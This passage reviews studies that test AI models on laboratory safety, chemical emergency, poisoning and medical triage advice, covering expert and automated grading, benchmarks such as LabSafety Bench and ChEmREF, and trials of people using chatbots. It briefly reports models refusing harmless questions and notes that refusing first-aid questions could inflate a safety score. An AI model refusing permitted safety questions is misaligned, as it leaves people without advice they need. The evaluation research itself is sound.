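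Several markers together are much more reliable than one. The eight chemists averaged 73.3% individually, but their most popular answer was correct on 99.7% of the questions. Their mistakes were scattered, so they rarely outvoted the right answer. A panel can therefore mark a system that is better than any of its members, if they answer independently. They should also settle on their answers before they see the system's, so that it doesn't sway them. The benefit shrinks if they all learned from the same faulty textbook.

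Marking is also often easier than answering. A specialist who would never have thought of an unusual interaction between two products may be able to confirm it in minutes once the system has named it and pointed to the evidence. So when a panel and a system disagree, the panel should look at the system's evidence before marking the answer wrong. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for settling disputes among markers. A senior expert decides each disputed item, and repeated disputes over one criterion lead to a rewrite of that criterion. If reasonable experts disagree more fundamentally, a larger group discusses the item and then votes. For hazard answers, a vote is a poor last step if the minority thinks the advice could kill someone. It would be safer to record the dispute and accept only answers that include the precaution the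 minority wants.

An experiment or an official record can settle some questions without an expert's opinion. SecureBio has checked some AI-written protocols by carrying them out in a laboratory, according to Cai. Markers can check answers to hazard questions against measurements of what two products give off when mixed, exposure limits set by regulators, and poison centres' records of how patients fared. When using patient records, a marker should judge the advice by what the adviser knew or could have asked at the time. The toddler who had swallowed an object turned out not to need treatment, but sending the child to hospital was still reasonable because nobody could know that before the X-ray.

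A tester can also find errors without an answer key by looking for contradictions. If a system advises going to hospital for a small exposure but staying at home for a larger exposure to the same product, at least one of the answers is wrong, and a tester doesn't need a toxicologist to see that. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in two wordings each and the advice conflicts on 8 of them. At least 8 of the 200 answers must be wrong, so the error rate is at least 4%. This method gives only a minimum because it misses mistakes that the system makes consistently.

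### Automated graders

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and a thorough test may produce tens of thousands of written answers. So testers often use an automated grader, an AI model that marks another model's answers. The grader usually gets a list of criteria for each question. SecureBio's World Class Biology test, for example, has "must-have" and "must-not-have" criteria. This format suits hazard questions because an answer can fail by leaving out a warning or by including a dangerous step.

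A grader is itself a system whose accuracy someone has to measure. Goldfarb and colleagues, who are all affiliated with Forum AI, a company that builds graders, describe how they do it:

1. Senior experts explain in interviews how they would judge real AI answers, and the developers turn their reasoning into written standards.
2. Other experts apply the standards to a set of answers, and the developers measure how well these experts agree.
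3. The developers adjust the grader until it reproduces the experts' labels about as well as the experts reproduce each other's.
4. They check the result on answers that they held back.

They tried this on AI answers about the news. The experts' agreement on whether an answer was neutral was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. Measured against the experts' consensus, the grader had an F1 score of 0.86. They also tested judgments about the choice of sources, where graders built this way did much better than leading models without the experts' standards. That is a reason not to leave the marking to a general chatbot with a short instruction. But the result comes from a company with a product to sell, and mistakes about the news rarely injure anyone.

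F1 would be a poor way to approve a grader of hazard answers. It is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

If 50 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, a grader that catches 43 of them and wrongly flags 7 harmless answers has an F1 of 0.86. A grader that catches all 50 and wrongly flags 16 harmless answers also has an F1 of 0.86. The first grader misses seven dangerous answers, while the second misses none, though an expert has to spend a little time rejecting its false alarms. A validation report for a hazard grader should therefore list misses separately, broken down by severity.

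Automated graders may also struggle with clarity and the order of steps, the features that matter most in an emergency. Advice about a spill can be dangerous if the steps are correct but in the wrong order. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried an automated grader on instructions for common laboratory procedures. They concluded that its accuracy needs more rigorous study and listed the sequence of steps and clarity as difficulties in writing the grading criteria.

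Chen and colleagues had the model GPT-5.2 rate the quality of their questions on a five-point scale. It agreed with the chemists as closely as they agreed with each other (0.919 and 0.913, on a statistic suited to ratings that are nearly all high). Its ratings still differed from theirs by about half a point on average. The chemists' average rating was 4.53 and the cut-off was 4.0, so despite the high overall agreement, a difference of that size could easily change the verdict on a borderline question.

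### What disagreement does to a pass mark

Published tests often don't report how closely their markers agreed. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. To check his own coding, he had three language models repeat it. The four raters agreed well on whether a paper reported such a statistic, with an alpha of 0.83. They agreed less on the vaguer question of whether a paper's statistic suited its design, where the share of papers each rater faulted ranged from 61% to 84%. Markers of hazard answers will probably also agree on whether an answer tells the user to leave the room but disagree on whether it "gives adequate warning", so the people who write the criteria should break such phrases down into things a marker can look for.

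Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for scoring safety, and 0.80 for deciding whether to release a product. Agreement among the neutrality experts in Goldfarb and colleagues' study would meet the 0.70 threshold but not the 0.80 one. Caban also warns that agreement doesn't make a measurement valid, because markers can agree perfectly on a test that measures the wrong thing.

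When dangerous answers are rare, disagreement about them is easy to miss. Suppose two specialists each mark the same 1,000 answers and each flags 20 as dangerous, but only 10 of the flagged answers are the same. They agree on 98% of the answers, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.49. The system's failure rate is 1% if both must flag an answer for it to count as a failure, and 3% if one flag is enough. If the tolerable failure rate is 2%, the system passes only under the first rule. A standard therefore has to state the rule along with the tolerable failure rate. When an error could kill, an answer flagged by either specialist should go to further experts and count as a failure unless they clear it.

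Human answers should go through the same process. Testers could mix specialists' answers in with the system's, remove anything that identifies the source, and give them all to the same markers. If the markers fail 4% of the specialists' answers, a system with a 4% failure rate matches the specialists, and a 1% limit would require it to do better than they did. Some of those failures will be real mistakes by the specialists, and others will come from the markers' own mistakes or differences of opinion. Until testers separate the two, even a perfect adviser may be unable to reach a pass mark of 99%.

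## What tests of laboratory, chemical and poisoning questions find

In LabSafety Bench tests from around the end of 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered 87% of a large set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety. People with laboratory experience averaged 66% on a sample of similar questions from the same test. But when models had to list the hazards in a laboratory scene themselves, the best one covered only 68% of the points in the answer key. What these results mean for someone working in a laboratory depends on where the questions came from and how the researchers marked the answers.

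### Picking the right answer and listing every hazard

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 four-option questions, 133 of which include a picture. Most are based on safety guidance from bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers with at least three years of laboratory experience served as experts and picked out the points that a laboratory worker should know. GPT-4o drafted questions about these points and replaced obviously wrong options with more plausible ones. At least two experts then checked each question, and when they disagreed, a group decided by going back to the original guidance.

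The researchers also had GPT-4o turn questions into 404 short descriptions of laboratory work, which experts checked for realism. A model answers four questions about each scenario in its own words, for a total of 1,616: which hazards exist even if everyone works correctly, what could go wrong if someone misuses the equipment, how the work could harm the surroundings, and which accidents are most likely. In another 1,512 questions, the model must predict the consequences of an unsafe decision. An automated grader, o3-mini, scores each answer by the share of the answer key's points it covers. Zhou and colleagues reviewed over 200 of the grader's judgments and found no mistakes.

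| Task | Questions | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 632 | GPT-4o | 86.6% |
| Multiple choice with a picture | 133 | GPT-4o | 85.0% |
| Predict the result of an unsafe decision | 1,512 | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% |
| List the hazards in a scenario | 1,616 | GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% |

The study covered 19 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it had helped to write. The table shows that models had trouble making a complete list. Zhou and colleagues conclude more broadly that models do well on structured questions but are unreliable in realistic scenarios. However, predicting the result of an unsafe decision is also an open-ended task about a realistic scenario, and the best score on that task is about as high as on the multiple-choice questions.

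In the other three tasks, the question itself helps the model a lot. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, and a question about an unsafe decision already states what is unsafe. To list hazards, a model has to produce them unprompted, which is also what the man with bromism needed ChatGPT to do.

A model that scores 68% is less reliable than its score suggests for someone who relies on the list being complete. Suppose the key has three points and the model covers each with a probability of 68%, independently of the others. It then gives a complete list only 31% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it would have to cover each point with a probability of over 98%.

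Models' coverage also varied across the four kinds of hazard question. On average they covered 70% of the hazards that exist even when everyone works correctly, 64% of the effects on the surroundings, 56% of the likely accidents, and 53% of the dangers from misusing equipment. Newcomers to a laboratory probably need warnings about misusing equipment the most.

The marking rewards long answers because it doesn't deduct marks for extra items. This helps explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, came first. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini both beat it. Most models gained more from going from 3 hazards to 5 than from 5 to 10. A limit would also help a worker who has to read the list. The marking doesn't deduct marks for bad advice either, so an answer that covered every point in the key and then recommended something dangerous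 would get full marks.

### Errors that depend on the answer key

Zhou and colleagues examined why models gave wrong answers. The most common fault was misplaced priorities. Models also invented facts, misread pictures, and treated a general question as if it were about one special case. In a scenario where students heat flammable solvents, GPT-4o kept returning to the danger of fire. It left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour, so it covered only one of the three points in the answer key.

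But some of the errors in priorities are debatable. One multiple-choice question shows a warning sign for a hot surface and asks which precaution is most important. GPT-4o chose insulating gloves, while the key's answer is to keep flammable materials away. Another question asks why workers should stop a common laboratory operation before it is complete. GPT-4o chose the risk of forming explosive compounds, while the key's answer is the risk of hazardous breakdown products, on the grounds that it is more general and more frequent. Someone who weights errors by severity might well prefer GPT-4o's answer.

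Anyone who writes a question about the "most important" precaution has to decide how to weigh an accident's frequency against its severity, and a model that weighs them differently loses the mark. In a real laboratory, the worker should take precautions against both the more frequent accident and the more severe one. Asking for all the necessary precautions would avoid the problem, but the answers would then be lists, which are difficult to mark.

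### How people did on the same questions

Fifty volunteers (15 undergraduates, 33 graduate students and 2 postdoctoral researchers) each answered 25 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry, physics or general laboratory safety. They averaged 65.5%, and the best scored 83%, about the same as GPT-4o.

The volunteers couldn't look anything up, and most took between 5 and 15 minutes, which is 12 to 36 seconds per question. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that GPT-4o is more reliable than people. They think experts with reference works could get nearly perfect scores, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also point out that laboratory workers normally review the relevant procedures before an experiment. The comparison does show that GPT-4o answered more questions about standard safety guidance correctly than a typical student could from memory at short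 notice.

No people took the open-ended tests for comparison, so it is unclear how bad a score of 68% is for listing hazards. A safety officer asked to list every hazard in a scenario might also miss many of those in the answer key, which GPT-4o helped to compile. Testers could find out by giving some of the scenarios to safety officers, with their usual reference works, and marking their lists in the same way.

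The comparison matters because students already use language models. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, over 10% said they regularly used them to design experiments or work out the details, and over 30% had at least moderate trust in the suggestions. Even a high score on LabSafety Bench would not fully justify that trust, because it would show that a model can apply standard guidance to a complete description, but not that it would ask about a detail the researcher had left out.

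### Newer models and biosafety advice

The trade magazine Lab Manager reported that the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* raised concerns about "current" models, but the tests predate most of the models people now use. Nobody seems to have published LabSafety Bench scores for the models of 2026, so it is unknown how many of the missing hazards they would find.

A different test, *LabOPBench* (2026), covers recent models. It includes 21 questions on the safety of experiments and gives two scores for each of eight models. GPT-5.5 did best, with 42.9% and 50.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3% and 40.5%, although it scored over 85% on questions about experiment notes. Each safety question is worth nearly five percentage points, so the ranking could easily change with a few different questions. Chance is less likely to explain why all eight models scored low, but their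 scores may reflect hard questions or strict marking as much as poor knowledge of safety.

*LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models that can interpret images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on the kinds of decisions a laboratory robot would have to make. A model's score on general multiple-choice safety questions poorly predicted how safely it performed on these decisions, which required it to notice the dangers around it. This matters for people too, because a worker who sends a chatbot a photograph of a lab bench also relies on it to notice what is wrong.

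Models that reason at length before answering did much better on *LABSHIELD*. Zhou and colleagues had found no dependable advantage from newer or reasoning models, but the two findings may be compatible, because answer length affected their result. The reasoning model o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o-mini when both could write as much as they liked, but better when both had to list the same number of hazards.

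Tests can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. *SciKnowEval* (2024) reported that GPT-4o excelled in its laboratory safety tests and that such models showed promise for safe laboratory work. Zhou and colleagues concluded from the hazard lists that the best models of the time, including GPT-4o, could not guarantee safe answers.

Much less of this testing deals separately with biosafety advice, meaning advice on containing infectious material, decontaminating surfaces and responding to an exposure. LabSafety Bench covers it for laboratories at the first three of the four biosafety levels, which set how strictly a laboratory must contain the organisms it handles. Its questions include how to respond to a torn glove and prevent the release of airborne droplets. Models did better in biology scenarios than in chemistry ones. But one of the main sources for the biology questions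 was a WHO manual from 2003, so experts should check the answer key against current guidance before anyone relies on the scores.

The other tests add little. The Virology Capabilities Test, on which models now beat virologists, covers how to get an experiment to work, and a model could do well on it without knowing how to protect the person doing the experiment. A test of that knowledge could start from laboratories' records of accidents and near misses. It should include cases in which workers don't know whether they have been exposed, because they may then be tempted to wait.

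### Chemical emergencies

American responders to a chemical spill or fire rely on the Emergency Response Guidebook, a 400-page manual from the Department of Transportation. They identify the substance, find the right guide and follow its advice on matters such as evacuation, protective clothing and first aid. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether language models could speed up this work. It tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 (70B), Phi-3, Phi-4, the medical model Med42 and the chemistry model ChemLLM, all of which had to answer from memory.

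| Task | Material and marking | GPT-4o | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert everyday names and identification numbers to and from other names | 100 chemicals, exact match required | 68.0% | 48.7% (Phi-4) |
| Recommend a response to an incident | 2,400 requests, which an automated grader compares with the guidebook | 52.7% | 25.2% (Phi-4) |
| Answer questions on hazardous materials | 865 multiple-choice questions from 46 online quizzes | 63.9% | 47.3% (ChemLLM) |

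GPT-4o had the highest score on all three tasks. Phi-4 scored 97.2% on a different kind of conversion, between systematic names, formulas and codes. Responders rarely need that skill, since they usually start from a placard, a label or what a caller tells them.

For the second task, the grader gave an answer a full mark if it included most or all of the guidebook's important points, half a mark if it included some, and nothing if key points were missing or wrong. GPT-4o could therefore have scored 52.7% even if almost all its answers were only partly correct, so the score does not mean that about half were right. Surana and colleagues describe partly correct answers that recommend protective equipment but leave out gloves or eye protection.

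Numbers were a particular weakness. When the guidebook's advice included a number, the models gave one of the right kind, such as a distance or a time, in only 20% of cases. To measure how wrong their numbers were, the researchers averaged

|official value − model's value| / official value.

GPT-4o's average error was 2.0, while ChemLLM's was 120 because it tended to recommend far too much. Excessive caution does harm, since a needlessly large evacuation takes up responders who could be helping people.

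However, this measure is too lenient on underestimates, the more dangerous kind of mistake. Suppose the guidebook's distance is 100 metres. A model that recommends 10 metres has an error of 0.9, while one that recommends 300 metres has an error of 2. An underestimate can't score worse than 1, because a distance can't be less than zero, but there is no limit for an overestimate. A test of emergency advice should report underestimates and overestimates separately and treat a missing number as an omission.

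The answers were also often too long. In the 20 answers that the researchers read, GPT-4o frequently included information that the question didn't ask for. Asked about the fire and explosion hazards of one substance, it added advice on protective equipment and on reassessing the scene, but left out that containers could explode when heated and that runoff could start a fire.

The quiz questions covered a wide range, including how often a driver should check a vehicle's tyres. The models averaged 75.6% on workplace safety and hazard communication, but 46.5% on the category that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. A model could therefore pass overall but fail on the most dangerous subjects.

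Surana and colleagues didn't test responders on the same tasks. A high score for recommendations would show that a model can reproduce the guidebook from memory, but responders already have the book. The most useful comparison would be with a trained person who looks up the answer under time pressure and may turn to the wrong guide.

### Whether the automated grader could be trusted

One of the ChEmREF researchers, an emergency medical technician with hazardous-materials certification and five years of field experience, checked a sample of the recommendations independently of the automated grader. The paper gives the sample size as 96 answers, and the agreement percentages are consistent with 96 answers from each of three models.

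| Model | Grader and responder agreed | Grader's average score | Responder's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 88.5% | 69.8% | 62.0% |
| Phi-4 | 94.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 69.3% | 68.8% |

For GPT-4o, the two averages differ by only half a percentage point, but the grader and the responder disagreed on nearly a quarter of the answers. The grader was too generous with some and too harsh with others, and the differences cancelled out. The grader is good enough for comparing models' averages but not for approving a product, because some of the answers it marked too generously may have been dangerous, and the averages can't show how many.

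The sample scores are also hard to reconcile with the main results. Phi-4 had the lowest score on the full task, 25.2%, but the highest in the sample, 86.5% by the grader's marks. Either the sample was very different from the rest of the task, or the two figures measure different things. The paper also names the grader as GPT-4-Turbo in one place and GPT-4o in another. If it was GPT-4o, one of the tested models was grading its own answers. The check is worth copying, but with a random sample and several responders from outside the project.

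### Questions with a single checkable answer

Testers can avoid automated graders by asking only questions with one definite answer. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses yes-or-no questions to test knowledge of chemical properties and precautions. The questions combine about 1,700 substances with templates, and the answers come from the substances' official hazard classes. The models tested included GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and none did much better than guessing.

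Han and colleagues suggest two reasons for these results. Models break chemical names into pieces of about four to six characters, which loses information about the chemical structure. The names and properties of specialised substances are also rare in the text that models learn from. Someone asking about a well-known household cleaning product would probably get better answers than the models gave in these tests.

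Vicuna-7B, a small open model, seemed to do surprisingly well, with an F1 score close to GPT-4's. The researchers attributed this to bias in its guesses, which can raise F1. For example, if half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" finds all of them and is right half the time, so its F1 is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A yes-or-no test should therefore report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no".

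Generating questions from hazard classes can also produce a misleading answer key. One sample question is whether a substance needs well-ventilated storage "due to its compressed nature". The key's answer is "no" because the substance isn't a compressed gas. But it is classified as toxic, so a model that answered "yes" would be wrong about the reason but might still give the safer advice. The 2024 tests are now mainly of historical interest, but this problem could affect any test that software generates from a database.

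*SafeSci*, a test from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has more than 250,000 questions in seven scientific fields. It separates knowledge that a model should share, such as first aid for a chemical spill, from harmful requests that it should refuse. Without that separation, a model could raise its safety score by refusing first-aid questions. The researchers tested 24 models and found them careful in some areas and lax in others. The models also refused some harmless questions.

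All the questions in *SafeSci* have checkable answers, which removes the grader's errors and makes a very large test practical. However, such questions usually can't reveal an omission. They can test whether a model can identify the correct first step, but not whether it would include that step when answering a vague question. Testers need checkable questions to cover many topics and a smaller number of written answers for experts to read.

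### Poisoning cases

The most encouraging recent results come from medicine. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 25 descriptions of complex or rare poisonings that a panel of medical faculty had selected. Perplexity, Gemini and OpenEvidence each diagnosed 24 cases correctly. The other four, including DeepSeek, Microsoft Copilot and GPT 4.0, diagnosed 22 or 23 correctly. Their initial treatment plans were sound in 84% to 100% of cases.

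The best and worst systems differed by only two cases, which is too few to rank them. The conference abstract doesn't give most of the systems' versions, so it is hard to repeat the test or to know whether the results apply to the systems people use today. It also reports no scores for doctors on the same cases.

Accurate diagnosis didn't guarantee good advice. Brown and colleagues found that Gemini and DeepSeek were more prone to unsupported recommendations, even though Gemini was among the three most accurate systems. GPT 4.0 sometimes gave specific doses or details of antidotes that needed careful checking. The descriptions also included the findings a clinician would have collected. The study therefore supports using these systems to suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, but provides much less evidence about whether they can advise someone at home who doesn't know what a child has swallowed.

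Two older studies found much lower scores but are still useful because they repeated each question. In *Emergency Medicine Assistants in the Field of Toxicology*, Bedel, Bedel and colleagues (2024) wrote 20 multiple-choice questions from an emergency medicine textbook. GPT-3.5 and a version of Gemini each answered the set 20 times, in varying order, and 28 emergency doctors, nearly all still in specialist training, answered it once. The average scores were close, and the study concludes that the models respond similarly to the doctors, but the results for individual questions show an important difference.

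| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Questions right on every attempt, or by every doctor | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Questions wrong on every attempt, or by every doctor | 5 | 3 | 0 |

On every question, at least five of the 28 doctors were right and at least six were wrong. GPT-3.5 got five questions wrong all 20 times it was asked, including one that 22 doctors answered correctly. Asking a second doctor might have corrected a first doctor's mistake on those five questions, but asking GPT-3.5 again never produced a right answer. Asking a different model could help, because Gemini answered two of the five correctly every time.

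In *Assessing the accuracy and consistency of answers by ChatGPT*, Qiu and Zhou (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 44 questions about carbon monoxide poisoning from an exam-preparation app for Chinese doctors. In December 2023 they asked each question ten times in Chinese and ten times in English. GPT-3.5 answered correctly 61% of the time in Chinese and 57% in English. On treatment questions, it scored 65% in Chinese and 49% in English.

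They measured consistency with Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a set of answers is. Their published values match the formula

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of the ten attempts that were right. H is 1 when half the attempts are right, and 0 when all or none are. In English, 24 of the 44 questions had an entropy of zero, which sounds reassuring. But GPT-3.5 got 15 of those right every time and the other nine wrong every time.

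The model answered 9 of the 44 questions (about 20%) correctly on all 20 attempts in both languages, which is far below its average accuracy. It answered two questions correctly every time in Chinese and incorrectly every time in English. The researchers translated the questions themselves, so poor translation might explain some of these differences, but people who ask in a second language don't always word their questions perfectly either.

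GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the 2026 scores suggest that accuracy on poisoning questions has improved a great deal. The studies used different questions, so we can't tell from them how large the improvement is. The newer study also doesn't report how often a system gave the same correct diagnosis when asked again. Repeating each of its 25 cases ten times would measure this and take little work.

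### Whether extra training or retrieval helps

Developers can try to correct these weaknesses by training a model further on safety questions. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on half of the text-only multiple-choice questions and half of the scenarios, then tested it on the rest. Its scores rose by 5% to 10%. At listing hazards, it nearly matched DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Training on hazard lists improved its predictions of the consequences of unsafe decisions more than training on those predictions did.

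It is uncertain how much of this gain would carry over to real use. GPT-4o wrote the model answers for the scenarios using the test's key, so that they covered every point. Llama may have learned more about safety, or it may have learned what this kind of key tends to contain. Scenarios by different writers would help to tell which. The researchers also didn't try the training on large models, which have less room to improve.

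Specialised training can fail as well. ChemLLM was trained on 7 million chemistry questions and answers, yet it came last of the six ChEmREF models on the hazardous-materials quizzes. Surana and colleagues suggest that it may have lost some of the broader knowledge that emergencies require as a result of this training. ChemLLM is also much smaller than most of its competitors, so a fairer test would compare it with the same model before the chemistry training. *SafeSci* reports significant gains in safety from training on its own set of 1.5 million examples. But its definition of safety includes refusing harmful requests, so a gain doesn't necessarily mean better first-aid advice.

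The other obvious remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Zhou and colleagues retrieved two passages for each question from their collection of official guidance. Most models did worse with these passages, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, even though the researchers had also used much of the guidance as a source for the questions. They think general safety passages distracted the models from the details of the question. They tried only a simple form of retrieval, and a better search might have found more useful passages.

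Han and colleagues had more success when they let GPT-4o use Google Search and Wikipedia on a small sample of their questions on chemical properties. Its accuracy improved, although it failed more often to finish within the permitted number of steps. The results may differ because someone can look up whether a substance irritates the eyes, while the hazards of a particular experiment depend on how several facts combine.

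Retrieval should therefore suit chemical emergencies, where the official advice already exists in writing. Surana and colleagues propose giving models the whole guidebook. A product could go further and display the official text unchanged, so that the model wouldn't have to reproduce distances or warnings. The product would still have to find the right guide. GPT-4o exactly matched everyday names and identification numbers with other names only 68% of the time. Some of its misses may have been acceptable synonyms, but others could send a responder to advice for a different chemical. The product should show which substance its advice is for and ask the responder to check that against the label.

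## Whether test scores predict what happens when people use the answers

Even if a product always found the right official advice, people could still be hurt, because a user might describe the situation badly, misunderstand the reply or fail to act on it correctly.

Suppose a toddler has got into the cupboard under the sink. The parent may type "bathroom cleaner" when the bottle holds drain cleaner. The chatbot may answer straight away when it should ask which product it was and whether any got into the child's eyes. The parent may take "rinse thoroughly" to mean a few seconds under the tap, or may understand the advice but put off calling the poison centre because the child seems fine. In all these cases, the chatbot would still get full marks on a test question that named the product and the parts of the body it reached. If describing, asking, understanding and acting each go right 90%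 of the time, independently, only about 66% of cases end well, even if the chatbot is always right once it has the facts.

### Members of the public with three chatbots

The best measurement of these losses comes from a trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

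The experimenters randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The experimenters also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
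|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. So using the chatbots did not improve on the available alternative, even though the chatbots could answer most of the questions correctly.

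On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Even when a chatbot did mention a relevant condition, the participant often left it out of the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than picking at random from the suggestions.

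Small differences in wording also affected the chatbot's advice. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course 57.3% of the time, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they were either always right or always wrong. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get right. A developer who replaced human testers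 with simulated ones would therefore have overestimated how well people did with the chatbots and missed much of the variation between users.

The trial's main weaknesses are that its participants were paid volunteers who weren't ill and that they used models from autumn 2024. OpenAI says it has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

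A 2025 trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, suggests that the type of tool matters. Participants judged how urgently a case needed care, then consulted either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checker app, and judged again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. ChatGPT may still have made its users more cautious. They recognised fewer cases that needed only self-care (down from 16.3% to 8.1%) and seemed to recognise more emergencies (up from 68.2% to 90.9%), although the increase wasn't statistically significant.

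When participants started with the wrong judgement and Ada gave the right advice, they switched to the right decision in only 63 of 170 cases (37%). At that rate, even an app that always gave the right advice would have raised participants' accuracy to only about 71%.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for the public, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Doctors wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether a friend or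 relative had given an opinion. In each of the 960 responses, the tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

ChatGPT Health made the news for under-triaging 52% of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, which covered only two illnesses. The tool under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32 (16%). The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the tool missed none in 128 responses. Including those responses would have lowered the overall rate to 17%.

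The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general, but it does show a specific weakness. The tool did well when the illness was obviously an emergency and badly when the danger was that the patient might get worse. In one asthma case, it described a rising carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted the sign partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. On a test of medical knowledge, it would have received credit for spotting the sign.

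A companion's opinion had a clear effect only in borderline cases, for which the doctors had accepted either of two levels. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when a companion had given an opinion and in 3.3% when nobody had. (The published odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a model that allows for differences between vignettes. The raw percentages give about 4.5.) Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, a slim majority that Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasise, but eight of the 40 occurred when nobody had given an opinion. Some companions also raised false alarms instead of playing the symptoms down. Of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. Companions' opinions therefore seem to sway the tool, but the test provides little evidence that a reassuring companion leads it to give dangerous advice.

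### What happened when others changed the format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test did not reflect how people usually use ChatGPT for health conversations. The test's instructions did require the tool to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the test was, if anything, too easy, because real users describe their symptoms less completely. Bean and colleagues' transcripts support that claim about users, but in a real conversation the chatbot can also ask questions, so the test could be easier or harder than real use.

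*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 60 vignettes. It used one of the 16 conditions and varied the format.

| Format | Answers within the accepted range, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, model must choose a level | 81.8% | 16.7% |
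| Original wording, model answers freely | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, model answers freely | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, model must choose a level | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across formats, but the under-triage rate was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the difference in under-triage.

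The marks often understated how careful the free answers were. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two automated graders had to reduce each answer to its main recommendation, so they often marked this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free answers made urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

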